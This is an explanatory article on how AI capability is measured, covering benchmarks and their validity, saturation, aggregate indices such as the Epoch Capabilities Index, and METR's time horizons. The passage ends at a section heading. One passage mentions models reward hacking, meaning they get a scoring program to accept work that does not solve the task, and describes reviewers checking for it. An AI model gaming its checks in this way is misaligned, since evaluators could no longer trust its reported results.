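# Aggregate and domain-specific metrics of AI capability

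## What AI capability metrics are and why the choice between one number and many is disputed

An AI capability metric is a number that measures how well an AI model does some kind of work, such as repairing software or answering questions about viruses. Most of these models are large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text and then produce text, code or actions in response to a request. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different tests in 61 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Some researchers favor combining results like these into one figure, on a scale that all tasks share, while others favor keeping them separate because they think a biology score means something only to a reader who knows biology.

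### How a benchmark produces a score

Most of the numbers come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare models. In *Measuring what Matters*, a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) treat each benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. In their example, GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. The task is to answer grade-school mathematics word problems, and the metric is exact match, which means an answer is correct only if it agrees with the key.

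Before testing a model, the evaluator has to choose the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Making these choices to get the model's best performance is called elicitation, and two evaluators who do it differently can report different scores for the same model. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed require a particular output format, and a model that finds the format difficult can lose the mark despite having the right answer. Evaluating agents, which are models that work through a long task using tools, involves more choices. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, lists the design of the scaffolding (the software around the model) and the configuration of the sandbox (the isolated computer it works on).

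The most common way to score answers is exact match, which 81.3% of the benchmarks in the review use at least in part, while 17.1% have another language model judge some of the answers and 13.0% use human ratings. Exact match takes little effort to apply and anyone can check the result, but it favours questions with one short answer, and much paid work has no such answer. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks consist of complete real-world tasks.

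A score of 70% is still hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same tasks. A human baseline is the measured performance of people on those tasks, or the time they need. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in the review included one. One reason to leave it out is cost. METR, a research group that tests AI models, pays programmers at least $50 an hour to attempt its tasks. The journalist Timothy B. Lee calculates in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that one attempt at a 160-hour task would therefore cost at least $8,000, if METR could find anyone willing to take it on.

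### Why a score is not a capability

A capability is what a model can do when its user prompts and equips it properly. A score is evidence about that capability from one test on one occasion. Lewis (2026) writes in *General capability* that every available measure tracks something related to capability but clearly not identical to it.

A benchmark score can understate or overstate a model's ability. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair that had both problems. Some of its automatic checks rejected working code, which lowered scores. Models had also seen the software projects behind the tasks during training, and scores increasingly reflected that exposure rather than general coding ability. The choice of questions can mislead even when the marking is correct. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its problems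 use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. Bean and colleagues note that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models have struggled.

The issue here is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where testers wanted to measure traits, such as personality, that nobody can verify directly. Construct validity is separate from reliability, which means getting the same result when a test is repeated. A biology test that gives a model 80% every time is reliable, but if all its questions come from textbooks, it may be a poor guide to whether the model can rescue a failed experiment. It is harder for a test to be valid without being reliable, because a score that varies widely from run to run is poor evidence of anything.

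Benchmark designers often leave both properties unexamined. In the review, 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are best read as approximate because the review's own coding had limited reliability. When two experts coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. In this field, "reliability" can also have its common engineering meaning, which is whether a system performs as required without failing. An agent that fails one time in five is unreliable in this sense, even though a test might measure its failure rate very consistently. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) is about this second kind of reliability in AI agents.

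### Why benchmarks wear out

When MMLU, a multiple-choice test on subjects from history to genetics, came out in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, against 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. Lee observes that the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, close enough that the differences could be noise, and that companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

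MMLU is saturated, meaning that leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues consider a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that anyone has observed or can expect. Top models clustered at a low score indicate only stagnation, and a new kind of model may widen the gaps between scores again. Reaching the human baseline doesn't establish saturation either, because models can pass human level and still differ measurably from one another.

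To put a number on this, the researchers take the gap between the best score and the fifth best and divide it by the standard error of that gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE  and  S = exp(−R²)

The index S is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise, and near 0 when the gap is large. The standard error shrinks as the test gets longer, though the researchers reduce this effect by using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. If the top five models score between 90% and 92%, the index is 0.78 on a test of 10,000 questions, which counts as high saturation, and 0.98 on a test of 100 questions.

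Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 showed high or very high saturation, but that count depends on the researchers' assumptions. Varying them barely changed the ranking of the benchmarks, but when the formula used the full number of questions, fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. Age and small size were the factors most consistently associated with saturation. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

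Saturation can be good news, because if the test was valid, the models have mastered the task. But it makes a long record of progress hard to keep, since the record breaks off every few years and a new one begins with a harder test. Humanity's Last Exam, which shares a lead author with MMLU, is clearly harder than MMLU, but as Lee says, there is no obvious way to state how much harder. Putting results from different tests on a common scale would address this problem, among others.

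### One model and three readers

A hypothetical example shows why people who accept all of this still disagree about what to report. A developer releases a model and publishes its percentage scores on three tests alongside those of last year's model.

| Test | Last year's model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60 | 90 |
| Biology | 50 | 70 |
| Image understanding | 70 | 50 |
| Plain average | 60 | 70 |

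The first reader buys software for an insurance company and wants a model to assess photographs of damaged cars. The new model looks worse than the old one for this purpose, but the average score doesn't show that. The image score is more useful to this buyer, but it isn't enough on its own, because the test may not include any cars.

A forecaster who wants to know how fast AI is improving, and whether the pace has changed, needs one series that continues when individual tests drop out. The three columns move in different directions, and the coding test will soon saturate. The average provides a single series, but its ten-point rise depends on the weights. The rise would be 15 points if coding were counted twice and 25 if images were left out. Whoever builds the index has to defend either a set of weights or a statistical method for choosing them.

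The third reader is a biosecurity official who must judge whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The average is nearly useless for this. The biology score is better, but 70% could mean that the model recalls facts found in any library, or that it can explain why a laboratory procedure went wrong. Telling which requires someone who has done such work to look at the questions, and this is the simplest argument for field experts. However, the official may face a new model on which nobody has yet run a good biology test. A general score would then be useful if biology scores tend to rise and fall with it. How closely they do is an empirical question, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

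Guidance for evaluators does not settle whether to report one number or many. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), presents a January 2026 draft that covers evaluation from setting objectives and selecting benchmarks to reporting results. A separate NAAIMES document explicitly excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

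### A number from training, and five positions

Pretraining loss is a rival metric that does not come from a benchmark. Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a vast body of text through the model and repeatedly adjust it so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen before, and perplexity is the same quantity in exponential form. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. Anthropic's chief science officer writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that this stage is where models learn, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, so two models with equal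 loss may differ a good deal in what they can do. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reckons in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that the measure misses at least half the picture.

There are five positions on how to report AI capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it likens to an IQ test. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task, measured in human time, that the model can complete with a stated probability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by training loss. A fourth position favours separate tests, interpreted by people who know each field. NIST supports this approach in its draft plan for AI measurement, which rejects the idea of a single meaningful metric for all of AI and favours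 evaluations for particular applications and settings. The fifth position, between a single number and many separate tests, is the ability profile, which reports a handful of scores for broad abilities side by side. Bean and colleagues lend this approach support by advising designers to measure the components of a composite ability separately.

Hardly anyone holds one of these views without qualification. Epoch AI also publishes indices for single domains such as mathematics and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. Pachocki wants other measurements alongside perplexity.

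### What rests on the numbers

The most ordinary use of capability metrics is in deciding what to buy. NIST expects evaluations to inform procurement, and it asked procurement specialists and business decision-makers to comment on its draft. Akhtar and colleagues write that benchmark scores also influence investment and public policy. They warn that scores near the maximum often don't show the differences between models that matter for the eventual use.

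Forecasts depend more heavily on the numbers, because they extend a trend beyond the data. In April 2026, Lee extended the trend in METR's results. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every six or seven months, they should be able to complete tasks that require a week of human work some time in 2027 and a month of it in 2028. Such a projection needs a common unit, and any flaw in that unit also affects the projection.

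Safety thresholds require a developer to have certain safeguards in place once a model's measured capability reaches a certain level. In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something of this kind for the whole industry. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up.

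A week earlier, Pachocki had proposed in an essay that the pace of development be tied to a metric. Developers would promise not to pass common limits, set partly by perplexity, until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools to monitor them. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to collaborate on shared measures, while naming three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. A buyer who trusts the wrong number can switch to another product, but an error in the number behind an industry-wide limit would hold back, or let through, every developer that had signed up to it. Such an error would be easy to make at this stage because Pachocki does not say where the first limit should sit (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

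## The case for combining benchmarks into one index

A forecast or an industry-wide limit needs a number that outlasts the tests it is based on, and few tests stay useful for long. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, and that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. Supporters of a composite index, one number computed from the scores on several benchmarks, start from this problem. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a plain-language article, points out that a benchmark is just as uninformative at the bottom of its range as at the top, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%.

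Missing results make comparison harder still. Two models can be compared directly only if they have scores on the same benchmark, and often they don't. The paper in which Epoch AI's researchers first analysed their index covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, giving 6,802 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. Only 1,324 of these, just under a fifth, had a score, even after the researchers had dropped every model with three or fewer results.

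With all results on one scale, a forecaster could compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even though no single test suits both. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the post that launched Epoch AI's index, describes it as "saturation-proof" for this reason. The term is a slight overstatement, because an index stays useful after one of its tests saturates only if somebody keeps adding harder tests and runs enough of the same models on both the old and new tests.

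### Averages, win rates and Elo ratings

The simplest index is an unweighted average of benchmark scores. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) called this the "unspoken utilitarian" principle of benchmarking, because it adds up scores much as a utilitarian adds up welfare. They proposed using voting rules instead. A small invented example shows how much the choice of method can affect the ranking.

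| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Average | Tests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 50 | 63.3 | 1 |
| Model B | 60 | 65 | 60 | 61.7 | 2 |

Model A has the higher average, and model B wins two tests out of three. A win rate, which is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across all tests and opponents, puts B first. So does an Elo rating, a method from chess that gives each player a number such that the gap between two numbers predicts who will win:

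P(win) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

If each test counts as a game, B's two wins in three correspond to a lead of about 120 Elo points. Elo is popular where there is no answer key and judges pick the better of two outputs. Stanford HAI reports that four companies' best models were within 25 points of each other in voting by people. Under the Elo formula, a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the time.

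Both results in the table are correct. In the average, a point on one test counts as much as a point on any other, so A's 30-point lead on test 1 outweighs two smaller defeats. The win rate ignores the size of a lead. The choice of method also affects how a developer could rig the outcome. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own data as vote manipulation. Under a win rate, A's developer gains nothing from more points on test 1, but raising A's score on test 3 from 50 to 61 would turn a loss into a win.

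### What voting theory adds

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) worked out the comparison with elections in detail, treating models as candidates and tests as voters. An index is cardinal if it uses the scores themselves, as an average does, and ordinal if it uses only each test's ranking of the models, as a win rate does.

Ordinal indices are subject to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no rule for merging voters' rankings can meet all four of these conditions: no single voter always decides the outcome; if every voter prefers x to y, the merged ranking puts x above y; the merged order of x and y depends only on how the voters rank those two; and the rule works for every possible set of rankings.

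Win rates fail the condition that the ranking of two models shouldn't depend on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with three models and nine tests. Four tests rank the models 1, 2, 3, three rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten pairwise wins each. Adding a fourth model breaks the tie, even though the order of the original three stays the same on every test. The fourth model loses to model 2 on all nine tests but beats model 1 on three, so model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16 (the paper prints 17, an error that doesn't affect the order).

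Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages, but they have a related weakness. Suppose someone replaces the correct answers to half the questions on test 1 with random ones. The test still ranks A above B, but on average the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, and B now has the higher overall average. Zhang and Hardt measured how much such irrelevant changes could reorder the models on seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. The more a benchmark's tests disagreed about the ranking, the more an irrelevant change could alter the overall ranking. No benchmark achieved a better trade-off between disagreement and stability than a straight line between two useless extremes, a benchmark that repeats one test and a benchmark whose tests rank models at random. These results describe the worst case, so they give little indication of how much rankings usually change.

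*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) offers a more hopeful reply. It uses different voters, namely accuracy, speed and length of output, each of which ranks the same models on a subject of MMLU. The problems with combining rankings are common in these data. In 51 of the 57 subjects, majority voting produces a cycle for some sets of models and metrics. On formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. In 44 subjects, adding one model reversed the order of others when ranks were averaged.

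However, Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for every possible set of rankings, and real metrics may not produce them all. Majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction, much as voters may judge parties by their distance along a left-right axis. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and this condition held for every subject in 1,426 of them (41%). Index builders therefore can't assume this structure, but they can check for it before publishing a ranking.

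These results weaken the case for some uses of an index more than others. If one model beats another on every test, an average and a win rate will agree on which is better, and this is often roughly true when a new generation replaces an old one. When two models are close, the choice of aggregation rule can determine which ranks higher. The case for an index is therefore stronger for tracking progress over years than for identifying the best model in a given month.

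### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Averages and win rates don't solve the problem of missing results. A model tested only on easy benchmarks will have a misleadingly high average, and reweighting the benchmarks can't correct this unless someone first works out how hard each one is. Schools solved a similar problem decades ago. As the blogger datamager points out, the SAT, an American university entrance exam, gets new questions every year, yet scores from 2015 and 2025 are comparable. The method behind this is item response theory, which estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

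Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the idea to AI. Their equation predicts the score of a model on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The slope α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. On Epoch AI's published scale, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its predicted score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

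Take two models with capabilities of 1.5 and 2.5, and two benchmarks with a slope of 2.

| | Hard benchmark (D = 2) | Easy benchmark (D = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Model with C = 1.5 | 27% | 95% |
| Model with C = 2.5 | 73% | 99% |

The gap in capability is the same in both columns, but it produces a score difference of 46 percentage points on the hard benchmark and four on the easy one. In this framework, saturation appears as the smaller difference on the easy benchmark.

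The equation can also be used to estimate a model's capability from its score and the test's difficulty. Suppose the weaker model took only the easy test and scored 95%, while the stronger took only the hard test and scored 73%. Anyone who knows the two difficulties can calculate capabilities of about 1.5 and 2.5 and compare the models, even though they share no test. The difficulties are estimated from models that took both tests. If a model scores 95% on one and 27% on the other, the second is about two units harder. Epoch AI calls this method stitching, and it works only if enough models have taken both tests.

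Scores near the ceiling give unreliable estimates of capability. If the curve has a slope of 2, moving from 50% to 51% shifts the implied capability by 0.02, while moving from 98% to 99% shifts it by 0.35. One wrongly marked question on an easy test can therefore change the estimate a lot. Scores near the bottom of the curve have the same problem, and Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which few models had yet scored well.

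Nobody knows these values in advance, so the researchers estimated them from 1,324 scores. There were 255 unknowns: a capability for each of 179 models, and a difficulty and a slope for each of 38 benchmarks. The researchers used least squares, which adjusts all the values together to minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores. They added a small penalty to discourage extreme values.

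The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each C − D unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes has no effect on the predictions either. Celsius and Fahrenheit similarly describe the same temperatures with different zero points and units. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by assigning WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

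On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet sits at 130 and GPT-5 at 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

By the study's estimates, one raw unit converts to about 24 ECI points. Epoch AI chose 130 and 150 for convenience and says it may revisit the choice.

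### How well one number fits the scores

Ho and colleagues checked the equation by comparing predicted with actual scores, using R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions account for (1 would be a perfect fit). R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is a good fit for an equation that gives each model a single number. But the researchers had fitted the equation to these same scores, so the figures measure how well one number summarises known results, not how well it would predict results on a new kind of test.

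The main assumption is that one number can usefully summarize AI capability. The researchers acknowledge in a section heading that AI capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number", but they used one mainly for simplicity, to see whether it would be informative. Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

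Another weakness is that ECI treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to single questions, but for many benchmarks only the overall percentage is available. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, its results would count roughly twice, even though no model had answered any new questions. Epoch AI can avoid this where it has answers to individual questions. For a mathematics index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, it fitted a difficulty and a slope to each question.

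The index also has the flaws of the benchmarks it combines, and Ho and colleagues note that their set probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest that users who distrust a benchmark could drop it or give it less weight. This partly answers the objection, but two careful analysts could then publish different indices from the same results.

### Epoch AI's current method

Epoch AI has kept the equation but now estimates its values with a Bayesian fit, which its *Methodology* describes. Its *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the current index. The founding study used least squares, which gives one best value for each unknown, and its error bars came from an ad hoc method of shifting a model's value until the fit became 5% worse. A Bayesian fit gives a range of plausible values with a probability for each. The published ECI is the probability-weighted mean of those values, and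 Epoch AI reports it with a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

The new method assumes a separate noise level for each benchmark, with less scatter as expected scores approach 0% or 100%. At an expected score of 95%, the scatter is less than half of what it is at 50%. A model now needs at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90% to get an index value, which excludes models with results only from tests that were far too easy or too hard for them. WinoGrande no longer has a special role, because the zero point and unit now come from all the benchmarks together, before the final conversion to 130 and 150.

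Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no uncertainty in their published values because they define the scale, but Epoch AI knows their true abilities no better than other models'. The interval around any other model's score describes the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

### How Artificial Analysis builds its index

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, fills the gaps in the data by running the tests itself, which lets it use a weighted average. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index, current since November 2026, combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories.

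| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | 15% | Business projects lasting several weeks |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Workflows across several business apps |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | 5% | Questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Code changes that a maintainer would accept |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Tasks on a computer's command line |
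| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Scientific work on the command line |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | 10% | Physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience | 15% | Factual knowledge, including not inventing answers |
| General | HLE-Diamond | 10% | Difficult knowledge and reasoning questions |

Besides choosing the weights in the table, Artificial Analysis must decide how to convert AA-Briefcase's Elo rating before averaging. It subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 therefore becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to the 100-point index. A gain of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points, as much as a 15-percentage-point improvement on AutomationBench-AA. A different divisor would change how much an Elo gain counts relative to gains on other benchmarks, even if the official weights stayed the same.

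Weights can also reflect an index's purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology*, which covers indices for fields such as law and finance, weights each ability by how often it comes up in the field's real tasks.

A weighted average of this kind goes out of date quickly. The company published nine versions of the index between January and November 2026. Version 5.0 removed four evaluations, including the original Humanity's Last Exam, and added three. Harder tests lower scores, and datamager found that the index's top score fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later, although the leading models had clearly improved.

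To fix this, Datamager built an index in which a model's score never changes once it is set, so new benchmarks and models have to fit around the old ones. This keeps the history stable but also preserves any error in an early estimate. Artificial Analysis has since taken an approach similar to Epoch AI's. Alongside its weighted average, the Intelligence Index, it now publishes a Progress Index, which uses item response theory to compare models released years apart. Its *AI Trends* page uses the Progress Index for charts over time and the Intelligence Index to compare the current leaders. This division seems sensible, because buyers want the hardest current tests while forecasters want an unbroken series.

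### How indices are published and misread

Most readers see an index as a ranked list. A ranking doesn't show how far apart two models are, and when their uncertainty intervals overlap heavily, their order may mean little. A model's score can also change without any new result for that model, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever new data arrive.

Most people can't interpret an index value on its own, so publishers explain it in other ways, such as by comparing a gap between scores with a more familiar one. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models*, for example, put the lag of the best freely downloadable models at about 7 ECI points, or three months, and compared it to the gap between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5.

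Another way is to convert the capability value back into expected scores on known tests by putting it into the equation with a benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI publishes curves of these expected scores for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME, which imitates a competition for strong school students, and the much harder FrontierMath. In the underlying data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 130 on the index, scored 7% on OTIS Mock AIME and 1% on FrontierMath. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% and 25%.

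The shaded bands around these curves show only the uncertainty in the average score at a given ECI, and individual models can fall well outside them. In the same data, one configuration of Claude Opus 4.1 and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash both have an ECI of 138.6, but the first scored 40% on OTIS Mock AIME and the second 73%. That difference would matter to a school choosing a mathematics tutor, but the school couldn't see it from the index alone.

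Percentage changes in an index value are meaningless because the zero point is arbitrary. A rise from 130 to 150 is about 15%, but on the founding study's original scale the same two models scored 1.81 and 2.65, a rise of about 46%. Differences can be compared with other differences on the same scale, though whether equal differences amount to equal gains is disputed. Epoch AI's indices for single fields also need careful interpretation. According to Epoch AI, if a model has a general value of 155 and a mathematics value of 160, it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general value of 160.

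The most common mistake with the Intelligence Index is probably comparing scores from different versions. For this reason, Raschka (2026), in *AA Intelligence Index*, stores the version and date with every score in his gallery of models. He also warns that some published totals are estimates made before independent testing is complete, and he shows the category scores next to the total. Mistral Large 4, for example, has a total of 26.0, but its category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work.

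Developers' behaviour can distort an index in ways that better statistics won't remove. Developers may publish only flattering results, which Epoch AI tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. They may also tune models to popular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this tuning is more common among makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. That would make those models look closer to the leading ones than they are. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open Olmo models at the research institute Ai2, suspected that the Artificial Analysis index had the same problem. In his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that a careless reader of an average can miss one dramatically different result, and he has pushed for Ai2 to present Olmo's results without an average.

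## The case for human working time as a common unit

A score of 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index means little to a reader who doesn't know what 130 or 140 represents. METR instead measures models in hours of human work. A model with a time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours, and most people can picture four hours of work without knowing anything about benchmarks. In principle the unit suits any field, since evaluators who can find people to prepare a tax return or design a circuit can also time them.

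Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, call this idea capability anchoring, which means tying the arbitrary scale of item response theory to an outside quantity that people already understand. The Lexile Framework did something similar for reading ability. Epoch AI chose not to anchor its index, which lets it include almost any benchmark but makes the result harder to interpret. METR anchors its metric to human working time, so it can use only tasks for which it has a human completion time.

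Hours also have a true zero, which ECI points lack, so an eight-hour horizon is twice as long as a four-hour one, though this does not establish that the model is twice as capable.

### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates as new results come in. The procedure starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, such as writing a function or training a classifier. The shortest take a person seconds and the longest take more than a day of work. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result without human judgment.

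METR then pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with about four attempts per task. It discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one very slow person affects the result less than in an ordinary average. For times of one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about two and a half hours and the ordinary average is more than three and a half. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timing, often because too few people succeeded.

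Next, METR tries out tools and scaffolding for each model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a model gets the scoring program to accept work that doesn't solve the task, and rescore any runs where they find it. The process takes at least a week or two for each model.

The last step is to fit a curve to the successes and failures:

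log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds, t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon and β is a slope. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%. This is the same S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. But Epoch AI estimates a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance by timing people.

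On METR's original tasks the slope averaged about 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with that slope and a four-hour horizon has log-odds of success of 1.2 on a one-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. Its probability of success is therefore 77% on that task, and it falls to 23% on a 16-hour task, which is two doublings longer than the horizon.

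| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 23% |
| 64 hours | 8% |

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, which requires shortening the task from four hours to 48 minutes, or halving its length about 2.3 times. For a 99% chance, the task could be little more than a minute long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could badly distort the result.

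METR also publishes 80% horizons, but they add less information than they appear to, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers for each model and can't fit the short and long tasks independently. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) points out that getting better at long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose the model in the table improves only on long tasks, and the best fit is now a 50% horizon of six hours with a flatter slope of 0.4. Its 80% horizon falls from 48 minutes to 33, although it hasn't become worse at any task.

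### From seven months to under four

METR introduced the measure in March 2025, using 170 tasks and models going back to 2019. The time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months over those six years, though in 2024 the doubling time may have been closer to four months.

By the end of 2025, the best models could do most of the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. It also raised the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty for recent models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the times for the rest.

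The new tasks also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because they lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, and that such shifts are natural because it has no rigid criteria for selecting tasks. A time horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks used to measure it, much as an Intelligence Index score depends on the version of the index.

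Within weeks the new version also had trouble measuring the most capable models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the central figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the time people need for them was often a guess. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more at this level. METR (2026), in a note on modelling assumptions, reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

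METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. It reports a second measure, MCI, alongside the time horizon. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that require judgment, on which models did worse. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

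A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the original seven months. At the original pace, the longest horizon would have taken about a year to grow from the 12 hours METR had measured by early March to a 40-hour working week, but models reached that length by November.

### Horizons outside software

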